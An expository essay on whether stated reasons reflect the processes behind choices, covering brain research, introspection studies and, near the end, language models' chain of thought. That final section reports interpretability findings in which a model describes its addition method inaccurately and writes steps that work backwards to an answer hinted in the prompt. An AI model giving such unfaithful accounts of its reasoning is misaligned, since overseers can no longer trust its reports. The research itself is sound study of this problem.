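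Mice turned a wheel with their front paws to move a pattern from one side of a screen to the middle. They received water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. For long stretches, the pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time. On some trials it was invisible, so the mice had to rely on which side had been more common recently. They chose correctly on 81 per cent of all trials and 59 per cent of those with no visible pattern.

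The laboratories tested 139 mice and inserted 699 probes covering 279 brain areas. They recorded 621,733 units, some of them clusters of several neurons. Of these, 75,708 passed strict checks for being a single neuron. Signals about the pattern appeared briefly in the classical visual areas soon after it came on. They then spread to a group of regions in the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up gradually and also reflected which way the mouse would turn. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere.

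Finding choice signals in many brain regions doesn't show that all of those regions help make the decision. A signal about the coming turn may help to cause it, but it may also be a copy that lets a region prepare for the consequences, or a sign that the mouse is already shifting its weight. The hindbrain is close to the nerves that drive the muscles, so one would expect choice signals there even if the choice had been made elsewhere.

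Researchers have to interfere with brain regions to find out which ones matter to a decision. Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing a region thought to accumulate evidence for a decision sometimes makes little difference to behaviour. Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) found this in monkeys judging which way dots were moving. Inactivating a parietal area whose activity tracked the decision had no measurable effect on their accuracy, while inactivating a visual area that detects motion badly impaired it. Peter Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2021) studied mice that turned a wheel, much as in the larger study. Activity related to movement covered the whole upper surface of the cortex, but switching off small patches biased the mice's choices only when the patches were in visual areas or one frontal area.

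Silencing a brain region can also give misleading results. Danique Jeurissen, Michael Shadlen and colleagues reported in 2022 that inactivating the monkeys' parietal area did disturb decisions at first, but that the monkeys then compensated, partly within a single session. If other regions can take over that quickly, a lack of effect doesn't show that the silenced region played no part. Decision-making might be more widely distributed than silencing one region at a time can reveal.

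Recording many regions at once helps researchers work out the order of events. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, recorded from more than 20 regions while mice made sequences of licks, and traced where and when signals about the next movement emerged. An early signal is a better candidate for a cause than a late one, but researchers still need to silence the region to test this. On present evidence, several regions contribute to a mouse's choice, though not as many as carry signals about it.

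### Actions that compete

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed the *affordance competition hypothesis* (2007) to explain how several brain regions could settle on one action without any of them being in charge. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible. Cisek thinks the brain starts to prepare several movements at once, whereas in the usual picture an animal first decides what to do and then works out the movement.

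For the driver, these might include braking, swerving and sounding the horn. Each corresponds to a pattern of activity in the parietal cortex and the parts of the frontal cortex that prepare movement, and incompatible patterns inhibit one another. Other regions influence which pattern wins. Her knowledge of an oncoming car weakens the pattern for swerving, for instance, and her fear for a child strengthens the one for braking. Because the competing regions are connected, an action that gains an advantage in one tends to gain it in the others, until one action dominates across them and the movement begins. Cisek calls this a distributed consensus.

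His main evidence comes from an experiment he ran with John Kalaska in 2005. A monkey saw two coloured targets in opposite directions and had to wait for a signal telling it which colour to reach for. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex tuned to each direction were active at the same time, so the monkey seemed to have prepared both reaches. When the signal came, activity for the correct direction grew and activity for the other fell.

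However, those results were averaged over many trials. If the monkey had prepared a left reach on half the trials and a right reach on the other half, the average would also have shown both. Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller (2018) recorded from enough premotor neurons at once to examine single trials, and found that the activity represented one reach at a time. This removes much of the reason for thinking that complete plans exist side by side in the premotor cortex. Plans could still compete, though, if the competition is over by the time it reaches the premotor cortex or takes the form of switching between plans.

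*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a study of the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, contrasts the sandwich model that Hurley rejected, in which a central executive selects actions, with an ecological theory in which sensing and acting directly affect each other. A wiring diagram can show that direct routes exist, but not how much of a fly's behaviour depends on them.

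### Libet's clock

If a decision is a competition that takes time, it is unclear what it would mean to say when it happened. Libet tried to time decisions in the 1980s. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot that went round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of activity that precedes voluntary movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles moved, and the wish came about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously, and that people become conscious of it only in time to veto it.

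Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Dehaene (2012) offered a different explanation of the build-up. They supposed that activity *x* in the brain drifts up and down, changing in each short time Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*,

where *I* is a weak, constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and *c*ξ is random noise. The person moves when *x* happens to cross a threshold. Because the readiness potential is tiny, researchers have to average many trials, and they line the trials up at the moment of movement. Just before a crossing, *x* must have been rising, so the average shows a smooth climb, even though nothing was decided when the climb began. Someone who lined up recordings of the sea at each moment when a wave reached a sandcastle would likewise see the water rising steadily beforehand.

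In the model, activity constantly drifts towards and away from the threshold, so people should respond fastest to an unexpected signal when activity is already near the threshold. Schurger and his colleagues tested this new prediction by sometimes interrupting people with a click while they were waiting to move, and asking them to respond to it as fast as possible. The fastest responses did follow a build-up like the readiness potential, although people could not have known that a click was coming.

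On this account, the brain commits to moving when the threshold is reached, perhaps 150 milliseconds before the movement and close to the time people gave for their wish. There is then no unconscious decision half a second earlier, where Libet had placed it. But the model is built on a single quantity and a sharp threshold, so it doesn't support the view that deciding has no definite moment. It also describes a choice with nothing at stake. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) had people choose between two charities to receive real donations. The readiness potential was largely absent when the choice affected the donations, but it appeared when both charities would get the same amount whatever people chose. We may therefore learn little from Libet's results about decisions that people think about.

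Dennett's reply, in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), doesn't depend on what the readiness potential is. He argued that Libet had assumed that the person is in one place in the brain, where she waits to learn what the rest of it has decided. Reading the clock raises the same difficulty as colour phi, because her brain has to match the wish with the position of the spot, and the two signals take different routes. On Dennett's view, deciding is spread over time and across the brain, and the person is that whole process, so she isn't left out of the decision.

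This answers the claim that "my brain decided before I did", but it is less helpful about what belongs to the loop. When a doctor's hammer makes a person's knee jerk, a process in her nervous system also causes the movement, yet nobody says she decided to move it. Dennett needs a way to include the driver's braking in the loop and exclude the knee jerk. He can say that braking, unlike the knee jerk, was sensitive to what she knows and cares about. The difference is then one of degree, and some of her quickest movements will fall in between.

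### One person with two hemispheres

A more drastic test of the mind's unity comes from patients whose surgeons cut the *corpus callosum*, a thick band of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested these patients by flashing words and pictures to the left or right of the point they were looking at. The right hemisphere receives what appears on the left and mainly controls the left hand, while the left hemisphere controls speech in most people.

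When the word "spoon" appeared on the left, a patient would typically say she had seen nothing, but her left hand could find a spoon by touch among objects hidden behind a screen. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. Gazzaniga theorized that the left hemisphere makes up explanations for what the right one does. Outside the laboratory, however, the patients mostly behaved like anyone else, and their families saw each of them as one person.

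Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged Sperry's conclusion in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They tested two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. Both could report the presence and location of a stimulus wherever it appeared, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. But they couldn't tell whether two stimuli on opposite sides matched. Pinto and colleagues inferred that each patient was still one conscious agent, with divided perception.

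Gazzaniga, Lukas Volz and others preferred an older explanation, *cross-cueing*. If the right hemisphere detects something on the left and starts to turn the eyes towards it, the left hemisphere can sense the movement and say "on the left". Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Such cues can carry a bit or two of information, enough to convey that something appeared and roughly where, but not enough to compare two detailed pictures. This is much the pattern Pinto found. It is less clear that cues could convey an exact position. Even if they can't, the experiment shows that information about position reached the systems for speech and for both hands. Block would point out that it doesn't show whether one subject or two had the experience.

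Tyler Santander and colleagues (2025) reported that completely cutting the corpus callosum widely disrupted coordination between the hemispheres, but that about a centimetre of surviving fibres at the back was enough to keep them working together almost normally. So studying patients with a few fibres left can't show us much about a divided brain, and researchers need scans to confirm older reports of complete division.

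In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues found that split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when its items were divided between the two sides, as though each hemisphere ran its own search. People with intact brains were no faster when the items were divided. In 1994 Pashler, Luck, Gazzaniga and others gave four split-brain patients the refractory-period task, with one stimulus and one hand for each hemisphere. The second response was still delayed by about as much as in other people. So the patients could search both sides at once but still had to choose one response at a time.

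### How a queue can form without a central decider

This last result rules out one explanation of the bottleneck, that both choices need the same patch of cortex and reach it through the corpus callosum. Whatever makes the second choice wait must work through the remaining connections, which run through deeper parts of the brain. The upper brainstem could make the choices take turns, as a supporter of Merker's theory might claim, without making either choice itself.

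Choices might appear to queue even if no separate mechanism in the brain schedules them. Pashler suggested that the two choices might happen in different places and that each might inhibit the other while it ran. The competition Cisek describes works in much the same way. The winning response suppresses the others, and a response to a second stimulus can build up only when that suppression eases.

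This can't be the whole explanation, because a person can say "high" and press a key at the same time. The conflict more probably lies in the rules. The participant has to connect tones with words and letters with keys, and she learned both rules only a few minutes ago. If the same flexible circuits have to hold both, a tone might set off a key press. Sackur and Dehaene's subjects had this sort of trouble when the comparison began to work on the wrong number. Doing the tasks in turn would prevent such errors. Shared circuits would also explain why the delay can shrink with practice, as each task acquires its own connections and no longer needs the shared ones.

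So although the brain makes such choices one after another, each choice can involve many regions and happen at no single place or instant. The limit is on how many of these distributed processes can run at once. That limit would be evidence for a central decider only if one part of the brain settled every choice, and neither the mouse recordings nor the split-brain cases suggest that.

The driver could brake, hold the wheel and hear her passenger's voice at the same time, because she had long practice at the first two and hearing a voice requires no choice. If he had asked her which way to turn at the next junction, either her answer or her braking for the ball in the road would probably have had to wait.

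## Are the reasons people give the reasons that moved them?

A driver told her passenger that she had braked because of a child. But several processes may have made her brake, most of them running at the same time, and it isn't obvious which of them was her reasoning.

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that someone can have a good reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A man who knows that walking is good for his heart may walk to work this week only because his car has broken down. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an action only if it helped to cause it. Many things help to cause any action, however, and few of them are reasoning.

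### Four tests for real reasoning

There are four things people might want from a process before they call it someone's real reasoning.

*Difference* means that she would have acted differently if the process had gone differently. This excludes any commentary that has no effect on what she does. The test gives the wrong answer when one cause could have stood in for another. If the ball alone or the child alone would have been enough to make her brake, she would still have braked with either one removed, so by this test neither moved her. Asking about details such as how hard she braked helps, because two causes together may produce a harder stop than one.

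*Timing* means that the process was complete before the action began, which excludes explanations she made up later. This condition can be too strict. If she starts to brake for the ball and presses harder when she sees the child, the child is a reason for part of the movement, but the condition excludes it because she was already braking. It can also be hard to say when a decision is complete, as the dispute over Libet's experiments showed.

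*Range* means that the process controls several kinds of behaviour, not just one act. The knee-jerk reflex meets the criteria of difference and timing, but it isn't reasoning. The belief that children run after balls, by contrast, can make the driver slow down near playgrounds, look between parked cars and warn other people.

*Endorsement* means a person would stand by a process if she learned it had moved her. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who takes a drug because of a desire he wishes he didn't act on. The desire moves him, but he doesn't regard it as his own. So a process can cause an action without being endorsed. A recruiter who unknowingly marks applicants down for their accents might be horrified to find out, but the accents still affected who got the job.

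Applied to the driver, the tests pick out different processes.

| Process | Difference | Timing | Range | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting something moving in from the left | Yes | Yes | Narrow: braking and glancing | As an excuse, perhaps, but hardly as a reason |
| Expecting a child to follow a ball | Unclear: she might have braked for a rolling dustbin too | Only if the expectation formed within about a second | Wide | Yes |
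| Noticing the child | No, though unnoticed signals from the child may have helped | No | Fairly wide: she stays stopped and gets out to check | Yes |
| Composing her answer to the passenger | No | No | It affects what she says next and perhaps how she remembers the event | Yes, unless a recording proves her wrong |

A neuroscientist who wanted to know what moved the driver's foot would choose the first row. A driving instructor would be more interested in the expectation in the second row, because it will affect how she drives tomorrow. The driver would give her own answer in court, even though it fails on difference and timing.

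### Stockings, pendulums and job applications

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known case against people's explanations of their own behaviour. The two psychologists argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When someone asks them why they did something, they work out what would plausibly have caused it, often without noticing that they are doing this.

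In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at him.

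In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example they thought of in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Asked why they had thought of Tide, students said it was the best-known brand or their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pair, although nearly all could remember it.

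Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one hadn't.

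If people are only guessing at plausible causes, a stranger should be able to guess just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgement. Other women, who hadn't read the application, predicted the effect of each detail.

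| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the real effects. On the other three judgements, the outsiders did about as badly as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

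They acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further, arguing that the review was selective and that the data could reflect what people thought the experimenters wanted. It also objected to the comparison with outsiders. That objection has some force, because agreement doesn't show that both groups got their answers in the same way. Someone who stubs a toe knows it hurts by feeling the pain, while a bystander infers it from what they see.

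### The hemisphere that explains

In the stocking study, the experimenters knew about an influence that the shoppers had missed. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a more extreme case with a split-brain patient, whose left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had no direct access to what his right hemisphere had seen. Gazzaniga described the test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

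1. The experimenters showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right.
2. The patient chose matching cards from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controlled, pointed to a shovel.
3. The experimenters asked him why he had chosen the shovel.
4. He replied at once. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he began, "Oh, that's simple." The claw went with the chicken, he explained, and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

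Gazzaniga called the system that produced this answer the *interpreter*, and placed it in the left hemisphere. He thinks it constantly looks for causes and patterns, even where there are none. In another experiment, people guessed whether a light would appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80 per cent of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80 per cent of the time, and rats and the right hemisphere tend to guess this way. People usually look for a pattern and are right only 68 per cent of the time, the score they would get by guessing "top" on 80 per cent of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

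The shovel case is an example of *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. On the first two tests, the right hemisphere's response to the snow was the real reason for choosing the shovel. But the speaking patient would presumably have stood by his story about the shed, and it is unclear whether he speaks for the whole person. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga concluded in *A Divided Mind* that each hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. seemed to have mental properties that deserved to be called conscious.

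Gazzaniga's article describes the shovel case but doesn't report how often such explanations occurred. The case shows that a person can fluently explain an action without having the relevant information or noticing that it is missing. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains lack that information. They may have the same interpreter but usually supply it with better evidence.

### Choosing one face and defending another

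Confabulation clearly occurs in split-brain patients, but it is harder to detect in other people. The stocking study shows that position affected the group's choices, but a particular shopper might have picked the pair on the right even if it had been somewhere else. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect confabulation in individuals.

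In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Some people had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had as long as they liked.

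People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. People missed most switches even with no time limit and two faces that looked quite different. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said the interviews afterwards confirmed that people hadn't simply been afraid to speak up.

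Raters who didn't know which trials involved a switch found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the explanations were. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by saying they liked her smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reported a similar trick with jam and tea at a market. Shoppers tasted or smelled two samples, chose one, and then sampled it again while explaining why they chose it. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents, but shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

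Even if true and false explanations sound the same, it doesn't follow that confabulation is normal and truthful reporting is what needs proof, a radical reading that Johansson and his colleagues considered. A good forgery looks like a real banknote, but most banknotes are real. A person holding the wrong photograph may have forgotten which one she chose and be honestly describing what she likes about the face in front of her. The people who mentioned the smile also seem to have remembered something of their original choice. The experiment shows that people's explanations can fail to match their choices without their noticing, but an experimenter had to create the mismatch.

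### Thinking aloud

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought researchers had been asking for the wrong kind of report. In 1980 they distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 aloud might say, "six tens are sixty, six sevens are forty-two, a hundred and two". She is voicing thoughts she would have had anyway. If the experimenter asks why she split 17 into 10 and 7, she has to find new information, perhaps by forming a theory about herself.

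Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would only slow people down, while having to explain their thoughts would change how well they did a task. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people about things they had never had in mind. A shopper who hadn't thought about the position of the stockings couldn't have reported that it mattered, either while thinking aloud or when questioned afterwards.

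In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the prediction by combining data from nearly 3,500 participants in 94 studies. Each study compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03 that they couldn't distinguish from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent group. Both kinds of speaking made people slower.

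Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the number of studies makes the result hard to dismiss. There may still be exceptions. In 1993 Jonathan Schooler and colleagues reported that thinking aloud made people worse at puzzles that, like Maier's problem with the cords, depend on sudden insight.

More importantly, an unchanged score doesn't show that the spoken thoughts are accurate or complete, since a person could mutter irrelevant remarks without affecting her answer. In the multiplication, though, she says the intermediate results 60 and 42, which she needs to reach 102. If she had misremembered 42 as 48, she would have said 108, so her spoken steps pass the difference test as well as the timing test. Such a report is much better evidence about reasoning than an answer to "Why?", but it can include only what the person is attending to.

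### Renters who knew what mattered to them

Thinking aloud can't show whether people's later reports about their choices are accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* by comparing such reports with a mathematical description of the choices.

In two studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. A third study used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and people had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. Each study recruited 300 people, and the researchers analysed data from about 240 of them.

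On the standard model of such choices, the value of each home is

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

where each *x* is how the home scores on an attribute and each *w* is how much the person cares about that attribute. The person prefers the home with the higher value. The researchers also allowed for three common shortcuts. A person might consider only one attribute, give equal weight to all the attributes she considers, or note only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Once people had made all their choices, they said what weights and method they thought they had used. The researchers then worked out which weights and method best fitted each person's choices, and compared these with the reports.

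| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who identified their whole method correctly (chance: about 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People were therefore good at saying which factors had mattered to them, but only moderately good at saying how they had combined those factors. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained the differences.

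Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that participant's weights and method. These observers did fairly well, but the participants did better. The participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films.

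This surprised specialists. When 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for the homes, their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

The experiment made introspection easier than it often is, because the attributes were laid out in a table and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The fitted model is also only an estimate of how they chose. Participants may have done better than the observers by using private knowledge about themselves, such as memories of past homes, though those with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than those with less.

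The two sets of findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Morris and colleagues asked about considerations that people were weighing, while Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that nobody would offer as a reason. Both patterns could occur in a single choice. Someone choosing a home might know that she cares twice as much about size as about the kitchen, but not that she favours whichever home is on the right. Her explanation of her choice would be true but would leave out one of the causes.

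### Another draft, a deliberate process or a defence

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett argued that people who think they are observing their own minds are often theorising about them. On the multiple-drafts model, the answer to "Why did you do that?" is one more draft, and it may have effects of its own.

There is good evidence that giving reasons for an opinion can strengthen it. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg, Johansson, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people had given to a political questionnaire. People corrected only about half of the reversals. Their opinions later shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for those answers. Explaining can also help people learn. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results from studies in which learners had to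 explain material to themselves, and found that doing so improved learning by about half a standard deviation.

Dennett's account also allows for cases in which there was no settled reason to report. In one experiment, people chose the food they had earlier rated higher on only 64 per cent of trials. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* suggests that people partly construct the value of each item while they are choosing. Morris's results are harder for Dennett to explain. If people are only theorising about themselves, they shouldn't do so much better than observers who have seen the same choices. He can plausibly reply that a person's answer draws on drafts that also influenced her choice, and that observers have no access to those drafts. But his model doesn't predict when an answer will draw on the right drafts and when it will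 be like the story about the chicken shed.

The philosopher Keith Frankish treats conscious reasoning as something people do, much as they do long division on paper. In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), he described two levels of mind. At the lower level, automatic processes guide most behaviour without effort. At the upper level, a person deliberately talks to herself, accepts claims as premises and commits to acting on the conclusion. The upper level depends on the lower one, because she follows through only if she wants, perhaps unconsciously, to keep her commitments. Carruthers takes that dependence as a reason to deny that the conscious event is a decision, but Frankish thinks it explains how a conscious decision takes effect.

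Frankish's account fits the evidence on thinking aloud very well. When the driver plans a route by talking to herself, the sentences are part of the planning, so we would expect her to be able to report them. The account also explains why having to explain something can improve performance, since explaining requires extra reasoning. It fits choice blindness less well. People holding the wrong photograph felt that they were reporting a reason, not working one out, and the account doesn't explain that mistake. It also gives no obvious reason why people who weighed many attributes should know their weights so well. Someone who considers only size may be deliberately following a rule, but hardly anyone deliberately multiplies nine scores by nine weights.

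The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in a 2011 article and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves, persuade others and judge other people's arguments. If so, people should favour their own side when they produce arguments and be more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this with a version of the choice-blindness trick. People gave arguments for their answers to logic problems and later judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own argument rejected it.

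The theory explains why people produce reasons so quickly and confidently, and why shoppers mention the knit of a stocking and not its place on the table. It is less good at explaining solitary thought that determines an answer, such as mental arithmetic with nobody to persuade. It also has trouble with Morris's finding that about half of the people in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, and most of them could say which. A single attribute is a weak defence of a choice of home, and someone looking for a justification could easily have claimed to have considered all nine. Mercier and Sperber can say that honest accounts also help a person's reputation, but then they need to explain when people will be honest and when they will make themselves look good.

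These accounts are compatible. A person might reason deliberately about where to live, give her friends a tidier version of her reasoning, and later remember that version as what she thought at the time. The evidence best supports a mixed view, in which the accuracy of an explanation depends on whether the person paid attention to what moved her and how soon afterwards someone asked.

### Does one process have to be the real one?

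Sometimes all four tests pick out the same process. Suppose the driver hears that a road is closed and works out another route, saying each step aloud. She would have turned elsewhere if she had reasoned differently. She finished reasoning before she turned, she could use the same reasoning to give someone directions, and she would stand by it. We would naturally call this her real reasoning, even though many unconscious processes helped her remember the streets and find the words.

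When the tests disagree, calling one process "the real reasoning" means choosing between them without saying so. Someone who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know what would have changed the outcome, so the difference test matters most. Someone deciding whether to trust the driver with a school bus should care more about range. Endorsement matters for blame, because we judge people partly by whether they accept or reject what moved them. We face the same choice when we ask whether a language model's written reasoning is its real reasoning.

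Some explanations are still better than others. Whether the patient chose the shovel because of the snow is a matter of fact, and the patient was wrong about it. The driver can be wrong in the same way. If she means that she braked because she saw the child, a camera in the car could prove that she noticed the child too late for that to be the reason. If she means that a ball in the road usually has a child behind it, the camera can't settle the matter, but her instructor could learn more by seeing whether she brakes as hard for a rolling dustbin, which doesn't suggest that a child is nearby.

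## Is a model's written chain of thought its real reasoning?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers called activations through a fixed series of layers. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, their *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like the driver planning a route aloud, and it raises the same question of whether the words are the reasoning or only accompany it. With a model, unlike with a person, researchers can record every activation behind every word, change some of them, and run the model again.

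### Three answers

Wang (2026) sets out three answers in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. The reasoning may take place in the written text, with the activations serving mainly to produce that text. It may instead take place in the activations, as *latent computation* that need not appear in the text, so that the text is at best a partial report. Or it may depend mainly on the amount of serial computation, the work a model does one step after another, whether that work goes into sentences, hidden states or repeated attempts.

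A chain of thought should help under all three answers, because writing it changes the text, the activations and the amount of computation together. To tell the answers apart, an experimenter has to change one of these and hold the others as steady as possible.

| What the experimenter changes | If the text carries the reasoning | If latent computation does | If the amount of computation matters |
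|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a written step, at the same length | The answer changes to match | The answer often survives, provided the relevant activations do | Little changes |
| The activations that hold an intermediate result | Little changes while the text stays the same | The answer changes, even with a partial text or none | An irrelevant change of the same size does as much |
| Only the amount of computation | This can't replace a meaningful text | This can't replace the right internal states | Most of the benefit of a chain of thought appears |

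Wang also wants experimenters to record when a model settles on its answer, since this may happen long before the text shows any sign of it.

Written and latent reasoning can never be fully separated, because changing the text affects the answer only by changing the activations produced when the model processes it. The useful distinction is between intermediate results that the model has written down and those that exist only in its activations.

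### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable copy of parts of the network from 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped which features influenced which others.

They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum and leads to a feature for "near 92". The other looks only at the last digits, 6 and 9, and uses something like a memorised table to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

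The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school, but the tracing again showed the two parallel paths. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a different way, so the description and the method needn't match.

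The model in this example answered in one word and explained itself only when someone asked. Its explanation is therefore not a chain of thought, though the example often comes up in arguments about them. The explanation is more like a shopper's reasons for choosing a pair of stockings than like thinking aloud.

Two other problems in the same work do involve written steps. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the tracing showed it working out the root of 64. In the other, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The prompt included a person's final answer, 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

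The researchers also varied the answer suggested in the prompt. In the cosine problem, the model changed its steps to reach that answer, but in the square-root problem it kept finding the right root.

These examples are selected successes. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the readable copy doesn't reproduce the original model perfectly. The examples show that a chain of thought can match the computation behind it or misrepresent it, but not how often either happens.

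### A choice before the first word

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a simple decision: whether to use an outside tool, such as a weather service. They tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the decision from the model's activations just before its first word of reasoning.

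The probe ranked a case in which the model went on to use a tool above one in which it didn't more than nine times in ten, for both models and both sets of questions. Its prediction at this point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning over 80 per cent of the time.

A probe's success shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the choice, but not that the model uses that information. Signals about a mouse's choice likewise turn up in brain regions that may have no part in making it. Some of the information may also come straight from the question. In one of the two sets, some questions come with no tools, so the question alone is enough to predict that the model won't use one.

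Only an intervention can show that an internal state makes a difference. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations that preceded tool use, subtracted the average for the other cases, and called the difference *v*. They then *steered* the model by changing its activations *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where a positive *α* pushes towards using a tool and a negative one pushes away from it. They report that this reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. At the strongest setting, with the models writing out their reasoning, the figures ran from 11 to 79 per cent, with 100 examples for each direction of push. Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the network.

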